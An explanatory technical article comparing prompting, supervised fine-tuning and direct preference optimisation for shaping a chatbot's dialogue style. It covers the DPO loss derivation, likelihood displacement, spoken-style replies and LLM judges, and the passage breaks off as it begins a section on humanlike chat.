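# Direct preference optimisation for dialogue style, compared with supervised fine-tuning and prompting

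## How prompting, supervised fine-tuning and DPO give a chatbot a style

Dialogue style is how a chatbot talks, as distinct from what it knows. It includes the length, wording and tone of replies, and conversational moves such as asking a question back or giving a hint instead of the answer. Suppose someone asks how to keep a basil plant alive indoors. One reply is a formal list: "1. Provide six hours of direct sunlight per day. 2. Water when the upper soil is dry. 3. Remove flower buds promptly." Another is casual: "Sunniest windowsill you've got, water it when the soil feels dry, and pinch off any flowers." Both replies are correct and differ only in style.

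The language models behind chatbots produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. The model's weights, billions of numbers learned in training, fix that distribution. Developers commonly shift it towards a style in one of three ways. Prompting puts instructions or examples in the model's input without changing the weights. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on example replies in the wanted style. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*, continues the training on pairs of replies, one better and one worse.

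### What each method changes, and what it needs

Prompting is the cheapest of the three methods. A developer writes a system prompt, meaning standing instructions that come before the conversation, and perhaps adds a few sample replies (few-shot prompting). The style takes effect with the next reply and disappears when the prompt is removed. The model also has to process the instructions again in every conversation, which takes time and money. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Context Returns* that this may also expose the instructions to users. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights, whoever runs it can delete the prompt.

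SFT needs a collection of prompts, each with a reply in the wanted style. Training pushes down a number called the loss, and for a prompt x and an example reply y the SFT loss, in the form that Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, give it, is

SFT loss = −log p(y | x)

averaged over all the examples. Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the whole reply. That probability is a product of token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token, and every token of the example counts. The wording counts, and so do the facts, the length and any typing errors. Nothing in the loss marks which features of the reply are the style.

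DPO needs two replies to each prompt, one chosen and one rejected. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains that DPO does not need the separate reward model or the repeated answer generation of older preference methods. Including rejected replies makes the dataset more work to build, but it gives the model examples of what to avoid, which SFT does not.

SFT and DPO can both run on modest hardware with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves an original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B and A have width 8, training adjusts only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), which steers models towards emotions and manners of speaking, uses the same LoRA configuration for SFT and DPO. During training, DPO compares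 the model with a frozen version of the starting model. Switching off the added matrices restores that version without keeping a second copy in memory.

Knowing how these methods work is not enough to tell which one suits a style. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), a guide for developers, lists tone among the good uses of both SFT and DPO, but it advises against SFT where quality is subjective and against DPO for teaching a model a completely new task.

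### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO developed from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns from their choices to give replies a score, called the reward, and reinforcement learning pushes the chatbot towards replies with a high reward. Rafailov and colleagues used algebra to remove both the second model and the reinforcement learning.

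Write r(x, y) for the reward of reply y to prompt x, q for the reference model (the frozen copy of the starting model) and p for the model in training. RLHF looks for the p that maximises

average of r(x, y) over replies drawn from p − β · KL(p ‖ q)

The second part is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and the number β sets how strong the penalty is. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[p(y | x) / q(y | x)] over replies drawn from p. It is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability, and it grows as p gives more probability to replies that are unlikely under q. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards odd text that happens to score well.

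Both parts are averages over the same replies, so they merge. Maximising the whole is then the same as minimising the average of

log[p(y | x) / q(y | x)] − r(x, y) / β

Now tilt the reference model towards high rewards, and call the result t:

t(y | x) = q(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the normalising term, the sum of q(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible replies, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Written in terms of t, the quantity to minimise is KL(p ‖ t) − log Z(x). Since log Z(x) does not depend on p, minimising this quantity means minimising the divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero only when p equals t. So t is the optimal model, in closed form.

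As it stands the formula is useless in practice, because Z(x) is a sum over every reply that anyone could ever write. But it can run backwards. Take logarithms, rearrange, and the reward appears as a log-probability ratio between the optimal model and the reference model:

r(x, y) = β · log[t(y | x) / q(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

Finally, DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model of preference, a standard account of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that a person prefers reply y⁺ to reply y⁻ with probability σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so the term β · log Z(x) cancels, because it depends on the prompt alone and is the same for both replies. DPO therefore doesn't need to compute the impossible sum Z(x).

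What remains is a formula for preferences that contains only the two models. Put the model in training, p, in the place of t, and ask it to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. That gives

margin m = β · ( log[p(y⁺ | x) / q(y⁺ | x)] − log[p(y⁻ | x) / q(y⁻ | x)] )

DPO loss = −log σ(m)

averaged over the pairs. Many variants of DPO now exist, and Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, sort them by the part of this loss that each one alters.

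In the formula for t, β divides the reward. If one reply earns one point more than another, the optimal model multiplies the odds of choosing it over the other by e^(1/β). That is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1, so a small β lets the model move much further from where it started. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for one summarisation task. OpenAI's service accepts values from 0 to 2. OpenAI recommends starting at around 1 but uses 0.1 in its guide's worked example.

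DPO training gives more weight to the pairs that the model still gets wrong. Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one, and it multiplies both changes by a weight, which *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) writes as β · σ(−m). At the start, m is zero and every pair has weight β/2. A pair that the model already separates well has a large m and a weight near zero, while a pair that it orders wrongly has a weight of up to β. When Rafailov and colleagues left the weight out, the model could degenerate.

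### One pair in numbers

This example uses β = 0.1 and a single pair of replies. Before training, the chosen reply has log-probability −40 and the rejected one −30. Two possible results of training, A and B, follow.

| | Before | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen reply | −40 | −38 | −42 |
| Log-probability of the rejected reply | −30 | −36 | −40 |
| Margin m | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
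| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.371 | 0.371 |
| SFT loss on the chosen reply | 40 | 38 | 42 |

In result A, the chosen reply has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 6, so the gap has widened by 8. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.8 and the loss, −log σ(0.8), is 0.371. The pair's weight has dropped from 0.05 to 0.031, so further updates on it are smaller. With β = 0.5, the same movement would have produced a margin of 4 and a loss of 0.018. The pair would then cause almost no further change, which is how a large β limits how far the model moves.

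In result B, the log-probabilities of both replies fall, by 2 for the chosen reply and 10 for the rejected one. The margin again shifts by 8 towards the chosen reply, so the DPO loss is the same as in result A, even though the chosen reply is now about seven times less likely than before training. SFT on the chosen reply would have penalised this change, since its loss rises from 40 to 42, but DPO does not, because its loss depends only on the relative margin. Even in result A, the model is still about seven times more likely to write the rejected reply than the chosen one, because DPO rewards improvement over the reference model, which strongly favoured the rejected reply.

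The DPO loss on this pair also keeps shrinking as the margin grows, without ever reaching zero. Disagreement in human labels usually limits the margin's growth, since people who see similar pairs will sometimes choose differently. When a developer decides in advance that the casual reply always wins, there is no disagreement to limit it, and the length of training becomes a second control beside β. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* keeps β at 0.1 and varies the number of DPO steps to make the effect stronger or weaker.

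### Replies that appear in no pair

If both replies in a pair lose probability, some other reply must gain it. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) give a minimal example with three replies. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of 0. The data hold one pair, with the first reply chosen and the second rejected. A model that gives the first reply 0.1, the second 0 and the third 0.9 minimises the DPO loss, even though the third reply appears in no pair. The RLHF objective would rule this out, because it imposes an infinite penalty for giving any probability to a reply that the reference model never gives.

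Real models give every reply at least some probability, so the version by Yin and colleagues is more realistic. Their reference model gives the chosen reply a probability of 0.3, the rejected reply 0.2 and the reply outside the pair 0.5. Ideal DPO training on the same single pair can change these to 0.2, 0 and 0.8, which makes the chosen reply less likely and the reply outside the pair more likely. Ideal SFT on the chosen reply would give it a probability of 1.

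These examples show what the loss allows, and it quite often happens in training. Yin and colleagues tracked log-probabilities on 500 programming examples while training small code models. SFT raised the log-probabilities of the chosen replies throughout. DPO lowered those of both chosen and rejected replies, the rejected ones more, and the chosen replies' log-probabilities still fell when DPO came after SFT. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and produced it with a single prompt and one-word replies. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose.

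In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trace the trouble to the penalty. They proved that the DPO loss corresponds equally well to the RLHF problem and to a second optimisation problem, in which the penalty covers only the replies in the data. At the optimum of this second problem, every reply in the data, including the chosen ones, keeps at most 1/e (about 37%) of its original probability, provided that some reply outside the data has at least as high a reward. That condition is easy to meet because the data contain only two replies per prompt and countless others are possible.

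For style, displacement is sometimes less alarming than it sounds. A log-probability of −40 is a probability of about 4 in a billion billion, so users would almost certainly never have received that exact reply. Practically all of the model's probability was outside the pair before training began. A developer wants other casual replies, which appear in no pair, to become more likely. Razin and colleagues therefore call displacement benign when the replies that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

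According to Razin and colleagues' theory, the chosen reply tends to lose more probability when the model's internal representations of the two replies are more similar. This could be a problem for style training, where the two replies are often versions of the same answer. Researchers would need to check for each model whether its representations of, say, a formal list and a chatty sentence are similar. Razin and colleagues provide a score for measuring this similarity. In their experiments on refusing unsafe requests, removing the most similar pairs from the data worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

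### Making style pairs without human labels

Labelling thousands of pairs by hand is slow and, for style, often unnecessary, because a prompt can produce both responses in each pair. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) recounts that Askell and colleagues used a similar method, called context distillation, in 2021, before DPO existed. They gave a model a prompt that improved its behaviour, then trained a model to behave the same way without the prompt. The trained model matched the prompted one and freed the context space that the prompt had taken up.

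Context distillation is still in use. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, have the model in training write its own replies without the prompt, then correct them token by token towards what a prompted teacher would have written. On medical exam questions, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 59.4% without a system prompt and 66.4% with one. Without any prompt, it scored 71.0% after the older form of context distillation and 76.3% after the new form. These questions have right or wrong answers, so the scores provide little evidence about tone, but they do show that a model can keep the benefit of a system prompt after the prompt is removed.

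Butcher (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Counterfactual DPO*, applied the idea to preference pairs. The method generates two replies to a plain prompt such as "Tell me about the capital of France", one to the prompt as it stands and one with "be concise" added. It then trains the model with DPO as if both replies had answered the plain prompt, with the concise one as chosen. Because the training data omits the instruction, the model can lower the loss only by making concision its default. The method also works with the plain reply as chosen and a deliberately bad style as rejected, or with a good style as chosen and a bad one as rejected.

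Butcher tested this on Mistral-7B-Instruct, using 1,000 samples per experiment and a single consumer graphics card. The clearest case was a summariser that leaves out names. Before DPO, the model mentioned an average of 4.37 people or places per news summary, and an instruction to censor names cut that to 1.25. The DPO model averaged 0.20 without any instruction. Training had not removed the old behaviour, since the average rose to 1.78 when the model was asked outright for full names.

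Results were worse for a vaguer target, unbiased answers. Butcher compared the methods on BBQ, a test of social bias in question answering where higher is better. The untrained model scored 61.7%, or 67.0% with an instruction to be fair. Without the instruction, SFT on the "fair" replies gave 57.5%. DPO with those replies as chosen gave 59.4%, and the model's score on a common-sense test dropped from 81.8% to 61.4%. Training helped only when DPO used deliberately biased replies as the rejected ones, and the better of these versions reached 66.9%, about the same as the instruction alone. Butcher's explanation is that the model could not follow such an abstract instruction very well. If so, the "fair" replies were poor training data, and changing the loss would not have fixed that.

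OpenAI's guide applies the same method to a brand voice. GPT-4.1 mini expanded ten customer-service questions into 500. It answered each one twice, once under a system prompt for an outrageously friendly agent and once under a prompt for a terse agent without empathy. The training data presented both replies as answers to a neutral customer-support prompt. The model averaged 2.525 on a friendliness scale from 0 to 4 before DPO and gained 0.45 after it. The sample reply after training is warm but much more restrained than the emoji-laden replies in the training pairs. The guide doesn't score the model before DPO under the friendly prompt, so it is unclear whether the training achieved anything that one extra sentence in the system prompt would not have.

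Later work varies where the two replies come from. In *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026), the rejected reply comes from running the model again with the cue for the character's vocabulary removed from the prompt. The model writes a plan before each reply, so ordinary DPO could lower its loss by distinguishing the plans without changing the spoken lines. To prevent this, the study gives both members of a pair the same plan. Identical opening text contributes equally to both log-probabilities and cancels in the margin, so the loss depends only on the words after it. This is a good reason to use pairs that differ in style and in as little else as possible.

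*daDPO* (2025) describes a scheme with two models. A stronger teacher writes the chosen reply and the smaller student writes the rejected one, on the assumption that the teacher's is always better. (The rejected reply is then on-policy, that is, sampled from the model in training, and experiments on counselling dialogue bear on how much that matters.)

All of these recipes start with a style that a prompt could already produce, either in the model being trained or in a stronger one. Butcher says that preference training in general requires a model that can already write both kinds of reply, and that the training emphasises one of them. So a developer considering DPO for a style should first examine the best prompted replies available. Training can make good replies the default, so that the prompt is no longer needed, but if the replies are bad, the preference pairs will be bad too.

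Leaving the old system prompt in place after training can make a model perform worse. Wang and colleagues tested this on models trained by on-policy context distillation, across question answering, text games and mathematics. In 8 of 14 configurations, the model did well without the prompt and got worse when the prompt was restored, even on questions it had just answered correctly. Butcher saw a hint of the same effect in 2024. A model trained to stick to its source text was consistent with it 96.0% of the time on a plain prompt and 94.3% with the instruction restored, although restoring the instruction helped in some of his other tests.

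### What remains for closed models

SFT and DPO both need access to the weights. If a model is closed, so that outsiders can reach it only through a company's service, they can use these methods only if the company sells training as part of that service. OpenAI has done so, and its documentation still lists chat messages with the right tone and style as a use for DPO, but it is now winding the training service down. According to OpenAI's published timeline, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers will lose the ability to start new training jobs on 6 January 2027.

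Existing fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base model. OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027, so a customer who trains either one on a brand voice in early December 2026 can use the result for less than six weeks. DPO in OpenAI's fine-tuning service trained only on the last reply of each example, so it was better suited to teaching tone than behaviour that develops over several turns, such as leading a student to an answer.

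Besides prompting a closed model, users can sample several replies and keep the one that best fits the style. Rafailov and colleagues used this "best of N" selection as a strong baseline, with up to 128 samples per question, and DPO did about as well or better. The drawback is that the model must generate N replies for every one used. Users can also train an open-weight model on the closed model's prompted replies, where its terms of use permit that. A small open-weight model could also rewrite the closed model's answers in the house style, but this adds a step and could garble the content.

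### LLM judges and win rates

Style has no single correct answer to check a reply against. Researchers can count words or emojis, or they can ask people, which is slow. Very often they ask another language model, called an LLM judge, either to score a reply on a written scale or to pick the better of two. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons its replies win, and 50% means parity with the replies they are compared against. A win rate therefore depends on the comparison. Rafailov and colleagues, for example, report a win rate of about 61% for DPO summaries against summaries written by people.

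They also checked their judge, GPT-4, against human raters by comparing summaries from the DPO model with summaries from a model trained by reinforcement learning. People preferred the DPO summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 47% of the time when asked only which summary covered the important points better, and 54% when the question also asked for concision. The first figure was lower because, without the request for concision, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. On individual pairs, however, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other (67% to 70%, against 65%).

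Some benchmarks now report a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. Pipano and colleagues use one such benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. The correction is awkward for evaluating style, since length may be part of the intended style. If the aim is a chatbot that answers in one sentence, the judge's preference lowers its raw win rate, but a length-controlled win rate leaves out some of what the training was meant to achieve.

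LLM judges also tend to favour their own output, and text from closely related models, more than human raters do. In OpenAI's brand-voice example, GPT-4.1 graded GPT-4.1 mini before and after training. A bias towards related models would have raised both scores, so it probably does not explain the gain of 0.45. When a GPT judge compares a GPT model with a Llama model, however, the same bias could raise only the GPT model's score.

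## Replies written to be heard aloud

Most voice assistants chain three programs: a speech recogniser turns the user's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and a text-to-speech program reads it out. The language model learned mainly from text written to be read silently, so its writing habits are poorly suited to speech. A reader can skim a long answer or reread a hard sentence, but someone on the phone can't do either, as Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) point out in *EVA-Bench*. In this benchmark, a conversation can fail for wordiness even when the agent gets everything right.

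Clauses inside clauses are also hard to follow by ear. In "Basil, which suffers when the window that it stands beside gets cold, likes sun", the listener has to hold on to "basil" for eleven words before hearing what it likes. Researchers measure this nesting with dependency depth. A parser links every word to the word it depends on grammatically, and the depth is the length of the longest chain of links. Bullet points, brackets, web addresses and forms such as "1/2 tsp." have no obvious pronunciation, so a text-to-speech program may skip them, spell them out or garble them.

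Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024), in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, had people rate GPT-4's answers to 80 questions on a scale from 0 to 2, both as text and as speech. Ratings for helpfulness, relevance and accuracy were nearly the same for both. In speech, the rating for length fell from 1.70 to 1.44, for amount of information from 1.72 to 1.59, and for ease of understanding from 1.84 to 1.77. Listeners who marked an answer down for its length nearly always found it too long.

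### Radio rules and listeners' choices

Cho and colleagues took their instructions from handbooks for radio journalists: give each idea its own sentence, put the subject early, use names and numbers sparingly, and avoid hyphenated adjectives and tongue twisters. Their system prompt also rules out brackets and lists. If an answer has many steps, the model should give the first three to five and ask whether the user is ready for more. A longer version of the prompt adds five sample replies, most of which end by offering to say more.

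They also built SpeechPref, a preference dataset of about 20,000 pairs. The replies came from three models under four system prompts, from a bare one to the full radio version, at three levels of randomness. Annotators had to hear both replies to the end before choosing the better one, and they never saw the text. The prompts served only to vary the replies, whereas in the recipes for automatic style pairs, the developer assumes that the reply written under the style prompt is better.

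Cho and colleagues then used DPO to train two small open models, OLMo 7B and Falcon 7B, on these pairs, once with a bare prompt and once with the radio prompt and sample replies in the input. The table gives the average number of words per reply and the average number of characters that can't be spoken, such as brackets and asterisks.

| | OLMo: words | OLMo: unspeakable characters | Falcon: words | Falcon: unspeakable characters |
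|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 211 | 9.2 | 45 | 0.5 |
| Radio prompt | 141 | 5.9 | 40 | 0.6 |
| Radio prompt and sample replies | 109 | 3.3 | 48 | 0.4 |
| DPO alone | 175 | 5.7 | 41 | 0.3 |
| DPO, radio prompt and sample replies | 96 | 2.9 | 51 | 0.8 |

Listeners preferred every version to the original model, and the combination did best. On average, they preferred its replies to the original's or called the two equal in 76.2% of comparisons, according to the paper's abstract (the introduction has 75.3%). They preferred the original's reply in the remaining quarter or so. The 76.2% includes ties, so it is not a win rate in the usual sense.

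Comparing the combination with the same prompt and no training is a better test of whether the benefits of the two methods add up. The combination led by 19.2 percentage points on OLMo and 10 on Falcon. Each comparison used only 60 pairs of replies, so the Falcon lead comes to about six pairs, which chance could easily produce. The OLMo result is more convincing. Cho and colleagues suspect that the prompt helps because training then starts from replies that already suit speech, and the DPO loss did fall faster with the prompt.

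Shorter replies were only part of the improvement. Falcon's replies were already short, and its best version used slightly more words than the original, but in easier language. When that version beat the prompted but untrained Falcon, a better follow-up question was among the reasons 37% of the time. The trained Falcon could overdo these questions. When a user asked for help avoiding credit card debt, it said it could offer some tips and asked whether the user would like to hear them, without giving any.

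Cho and colleagues could not train GPT-4, but prompting did a great deal for it. The radio prompt cut its replies from 182 words to 37 and its unspeakable characters from 35 to fewer than one. With prompting, listeners preferred its replies to those of unprompted GPT-4, or called them equal, 88.3% of the time. Prompted GPT-4 also finished 10 points ahead of the best Falcon. It was less dependable, though. Even with the sample replies, 13.6% of its answers contained a list or something else unspeakable, against 1.2% for the trained Falcon. (Counting characters misses many of these lapses, since a numbered list needs only digits and full stops.)

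That was a 2024 model, and companies now adapt some of their assistants for speech themselves. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) compares 30 replies from each assistant's voice and text interfaces. Claude's median reply was 76 words in voice and 217 in text, while Gemini's was 44 in voice and 404 in text. GPT's replies were about the same length in both, at 113 and 118. These figures don't show whether a company used a prompt, training or both.

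### The same approach in Japanese

Spoken and written Japanese differ more than spoken and written English do. Speakers use polite verb forms, simpler sentences and sentence-final particles that signal their intent, so correct written Japanese can sound robotic or even rude when read aloud. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization*, worked with a model that takes spoken questions and replies in text. Its speech encoder feeds into Sarashina-7B, a Japanese language model.

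Zhao and colleagues drew their pairs from three datasets. They translated SpeechPref into Japanese and kept the listeners' choices, although those listeners had heard English, and translation may have removed some of what they were reacting to. For InstructS2S-200K, a set of spoken instructions, the model wrote several replies to each translated instruction, and a larger model, gpt-oss-120B, scored them from 0 to 100 for suitability as speech. The best reply became the chosen one if it scored at least 90. Another reply could be the rejected one only if the best score was more than 1.5 times its own, so a chosen reply with 90 points needed a rejected one below 60. They did the same with the opening turns of DeepDialog, a collection of everyday chat.

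The training loss mixes the two methods:

loss = w · DPO loss + (1 − w) · SFT loss on the chosen reply

The tests used 36 of the questions from Elyza, a standard Japanese benchmark, and 34 from SpokenElyza, a spoken version made for the study. For SpokenElyza, a language model rewrote the reference answers for speech, and a native speaker listened to them and made corrections. An LLM judge scored the models' replies from 1 to 5. On the spoken test, 1 or 2 means the reply has errors or doesn't do what the user asked, 3 means it is correct but in written style, and 4 means it is natural speech.

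| | Words | Dependency depth | Unspeakable content | Judge, spoken test | Judge, text test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 326 | 6.38 | 13.46% | 2.91 | 3.97 |
| Spoken-style prompt | 66 | 5.06 | 3.69% | 2.94 | – |
| DPO + SFT | 302 | 6.42 | 12.65% | 2.97 | 3.78 |
| DPO + SFT and spoken-style prompt | 78 | 4.97 | 3.24% | 3.44 | – |

In the second row, the prompt cut replies to a fifth of their length and removed most of the content that can't be spoken, yet the judge's score rose by only 0.03, or one point in total over 34 questions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that prompting alone may cut replies too short. This would fit the scoring, since a reply that sounds natural but leaves out half the answer can drop to a 2 and cancel the gains on other questions. An instruction to be brief doesn't specify what can safely be left out, so a model can follow it by dropping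 the last step of a recipe. Preference pairs can supply that information, because a short reply that doesn't answer the question should be ranked below a longer one that does.

The evidence for this is indirect. The trained model wrote only 12 more words under the same prompt, and Zhao and colleagues did not report checking the shorter replies for missing content. Preference training does not always prevent the problem either. When asked which nation had once colonised Goa, Cho and colleagues' trained Falcon answered only "Portugal", and the listener preferred GPT-4's longer reply.

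Prompting and training each added almost nothing to the spoken score alone, but together they added 0.53. The test was small, with a single LLM judge and no human ratings of the models' replies, but it agrees with the English study that combining the two works best. In both studies, preference training alone shortened replies only a little, from 211 words to 175 for OLMo and from 326 to 302 here. Context distillation aims to produce a model that no longer needs its prompt, and neither study achieved this. A developer who follows this approach should keep the prompt after training, since Cho and colleagues' best models had the radio prompt in the input throughout.

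Preference training lowered the score on the text test from 3.97 to 3.78, about 5%. Some of this drop may reflect a difference in style rather than lost ability, because the test's reference answers are in a written style. Training only the top four layers lowered the text score more (to 3.61) and improved the spoken score less (3.38 with the prompt) than training parts of the attention mechanism and the normalisation in every layer.

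Zhao and colleagues also varied the DPO weight w from 0.5 to 0.99. Higher weights nearly always gave a better spoken score, and they conclude that learning the contrast between the styles matters more than imitating good replies. They ran neither pure SFT nor pure DPO, but the low weights may have come close to SFT. If β is 0.1, DPO initially pushes up the chosen reply with strength 0.05, compared with 1 for SFT. At w = 0.5, the weighted strengths are 0.025 for DPO and 0.5 for SFT, and they are roughly equal only at w = 0.95. These figures use the SFT loss as printed in the paper. Many training programs divide that loss by the number of tokens, and if theirs did, DPO would have had much more influence at every weight.

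### A hundred examples against a system prompt

*Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, by Marquardt and Brule (2025), argues for SFT but does not test DPO. Marquardt and Brule work for Restack, which sponsored the research and sells a framework for deploying custom models, so the company has an interest in the result.

Marquardt and Brule had Gemini 2.0 Flash write questions and answers from Wikipedia passages and then rephrase each answer conversationally. They kept an answer only if its Flesch reading-ease score was at least 75. The standard formula for this score is

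206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

so short sentences and short words score high. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a very small open model, and two closed models, gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4.1-mini, through the training service that OpenAI is now closing. A reply counted as conversational if it scored 60 or more.

With a system prompt and no training, 23.1% of Llama's replies passed, compared with 29.4% of gpt-4o-mini's and 45.6% of gpt-4.1-mini's. After SFT on 9,000 examples, all three models had pass rates between 97% and 98%. A hundred examples brought both OpenAI models to about 90%. Llama's pass rate with a hundred examples ranged from 23% to 95%, depending on the training settings. Only 3 of 18 combinations of settings exceeded 90%, and all 3 used the highest learning rate and compressed the original weights to 8 bits.

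The losing prompt was not very strong. It specified a natural, conversational tone, a length of one to four sentences, and a Flesch score above 60, but it included no sample replies or practical advice such as using shorter words. Cho and colleagues' radio prompt doesn't mention the Flesch score, but it raised GPT-4's average score from about 53 to 75. That test used a different model and different questions, but the result suggests that better instructions could have closed part of the gap.

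The score also measures tone poorly. One test question was about the advantage of a CI/CD pipeline, a system that tests and releases software automatically. The prompted gpt-4.1-mini answered in three plain sentences, one of which mentioned "catching errors early and reducing manual work". Most people could follow that answer by ear, but it scored 43 and failed, probably because words like "automates" and "deployment" have too many syllables. The fine-tuned version called the pipeline "pretty handy" and scored 75. Since the same score had selected the training examples, the results show that SFT can reliably teach a measurable property from little data, but no listener judged whether the replies sounded better.

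### Speaking well and answering correctly

Marquardt and Brule found no loss of content after training, but they measured how similar in meaning each reply was to the expected answer, which could easily miss a wrong number. In *Think, Verbalize, then Speak*, Woo, Lee and colleagues (2025) checked whether the answers were right, using school mathematics and university science problems. These are their results for Qwen2.5-7B. The figures for reply length and unspeakable characters come from the mathematics problems.

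| | Mathematics correct | Science correct | Words | Unspeakable characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 92.7% | 50.7% | 154 | 67 |
| Spoken-style prompt | 87.6% | 45.1% | 87 | 11 |
| SFT on spoken-style answers | 68.7% | 22.0% | 45 | 0.04 |
| Reason first, then rewrite for speech | 93.2% | 47.4% | 42 | 0.005 |

A model of this kind works a problem out in the text it writes, so a short spoken answer leaves it less room to do so. The prompted model stayed accurate by dropping the spoken style on hard questions and writing out its working. The fine-tuned model kept the style and got many more answers wrong. Woo and colleagues did not test DPO, but nothing in its loss function would obviously prevent the same drop in accuracy.

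Their remedy was to let the first model reason freely and have a second, 3-billion-parameter model turn the result into speech. This also works for closed models. A spoken-style prompt cut gpt-4o-mini's science score from 55.6% to 34.5%, but with rewriting it was 53.3%. Rewriting adds a delay, however. With Qwen2.5-7B, the rewriting model had to wait about eight seconds for the reasoning to finish, or under three when it summarised the reasoning piece by piece. Models that reason in hidden text before they reply already separate the two steps, so they may lose less accuracy when they adopt a spoken style.

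### SFT and DPO on the same spoken-style pairs

Thonet, Rozen and Besacier (2026), in *Ready to Speak*, compared prompting, SFT and DPO directly. They built two small sets of preference pairs, one for a coffee-shop assistant and one for cooking instructions, and trained Qwen3-4B on 10 or 100 examples. The chosen replies are longer than the rejected ones and spell out prices, times and abbreviations, which the rejected ones leave in written form. This target is narrower than Cho and colleagues' because it concerns whether software can pronounce the text.

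One customer asked what a slice of banana bread costs. The model wrote "$3.45" both without special instructions and with a prompt containing 25 rules, including one to write numbers in their spoken form. After SFT it wrote "three dollars and forty-five cents". After DPO it still wrote "$3.45", and added that the bread was a perfect pairing for a morning or afternoon treat.

With 100 examples, SFT was among the best methods, but with 10 it did badly on the recipes. On a pattern-based score from 1 to 5 for how speakable the text is, DPO was close to prompting, with 4.01 against 4.00 for the coffee shop and 4.08 against 4.32 for the recipes. In a listening test with 14 people, DPO averaged 55.9 out of 100 and prompting 51.4, too close to separate with so few raters. FaST, a more elaborate method that samples many replies and fine-tunes on the best, reached 68.3. The listening test left out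 SFT, so the evidence for its advantage over DPO comes only from automatic scores.

A likely explanation is that DPO rewards any improvement over the reference model, even if "$3.45", the form on the model's menu, remains more likely than the spelled-out price. Reply lengths also fit this explanation. The chosen coffee-shop replies averaged 231 characters, compared with 221 for SFT and 292 for DPO. One might expect DPO to overshoot, because its loss rewards moving away from the shorter rejected replies and sets no target length. The settings may also have contributed. DPO ran at about a third of SFT's learning rate, for roughly 70 updates on the 100 examples, and longer training might have changed the order.

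In *EgoVoice*, Kim (2026) trained a spoken assistant that watches someone do a physical task and decides when to give advice. Kim first used SFT on recordings of human instructors, then DPO on pairs ranked by how well the advice was timed. The DPO version timed its advice better, but the SFT-only version's advice was more relevant.

Writing prices so they can be read aloud follows a rule that a hundred examples can demonstrate. Deciding how much to leave out of a spoken answer takes judgement, and a model might learn this better from the contrast between two replies. None of these studies tested that by running SFT and DPO separately on pairs that listeners had ranked. Researchers could do so with SpeechPref by training one copy of a model with SFT on the chosen replies and another with DPO on the full pairs, keeping the radio prompt in both, and having people listen to the results.

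## Sounding like a person in chat

A chat style that sounds human is harder to define than a rule such as spelling out prices, which anyone can check. Developers want this style for role-play, for simulated patients that help train doctors, and for simulated customers that test other chatbots. The aim is to sound like people in general, which is a different problem from copying one named person's writing.

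### A score learned from Turing tests

In a Turing test, a judge chats with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (*HAL*, 2026) used transcripts of such tests to learn what human chat looks like, instead of defining it themselves. The transcripts came from 1,116 games run by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. Dropping every game with a conversation of fewer than 50 words left 557. In these, the human judges picked out the person 54.58% of the time, only slightly better than guessing.

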